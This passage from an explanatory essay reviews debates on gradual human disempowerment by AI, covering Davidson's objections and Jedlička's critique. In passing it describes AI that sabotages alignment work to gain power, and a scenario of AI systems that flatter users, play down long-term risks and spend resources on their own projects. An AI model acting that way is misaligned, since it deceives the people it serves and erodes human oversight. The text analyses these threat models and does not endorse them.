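Even then, people could live on the income from what they own. Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, they may not keep much. Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Starting more copies is worthwhile until competition between them brings the wage close to $1, which leaves them almost nothing to save. Governments could also tax their earnings and give the money to people.

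Davidson accepts that this could leave most wealth and power with a small group of people. Whether a machine or a billionaire owns everything may matter little to somebody with no savings, but it does matter to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that humanity as a whole could lose control.

Living off property instead of wages also makes people more dependent on the state. A nurse who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who can no longer find paid work may have nothing to fall back on if she loses hers. Her shares are worth something only as long as courts enforce her rights, and if she owns nothing, she depends on the government to tax people who own property. Property already relies on the state, but today workers can also put pressure on a government by refusing to work.

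Critics and defenders also disagree about whether legal ownership would still give people real control. British governments act in the name of a king who has almost no say in what they do, and shareholders could end up in a similar position if nobody understood what their companies were doing. But British kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament's side before it executed him in 1649. If owners defended their position as fiercely, the result would look more like an open struggle for power than a gradual decline.

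Davidson thinks the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would be especially hard to disempower. Their AI advisers, if truthful, would warn them before it was too late, and there would be few enough leaders to make an agreement possible. He guesses that if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, the chance of every human losing power is about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

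Good advice wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though. Two rival governments might both know that they will eventually lose control if they automate their armies, and still go ahead because neither wants to be the first to stop. As in Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example, they would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating.

Davidson's other main argument is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, with millions of AI systems helping them find solutions. He thinks the threat is most distinctive if AI remains slightly misaligned for a long time, which he doubts would happen. AI good enough to help with alignment would make later systems better, while AI that deliberately sabotaged the work would be trying to gain power, which is a more familiar danger. He adds that letting AI make decisions isn't necessarily bad, because a well-aligned system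 could govern more wisely and less selfishly than people do.

He also tried to make the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies competing for customers who prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who hand more decisions to such systems get ahead of their neighbours, and then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that it's fine for an AI to spend resources on its own projects. Those who object deploy less AI and gradually lose influence. In this scenario people could still respond to the problem, but fewer and fewer want to.

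The sociological objection is that people rarely accept such large changes so passively. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, and voters may demand new laws, which could slow or reverse the trend. Jedlička argues that these scenarios treat technology as if it developed by itself, although people decide what to invent and whether to use it.

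If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the outcome could still be bad. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a breakthrough in AI. The most serious disruption could therefore come from conflict between people, possibly before any superintelligence exists.
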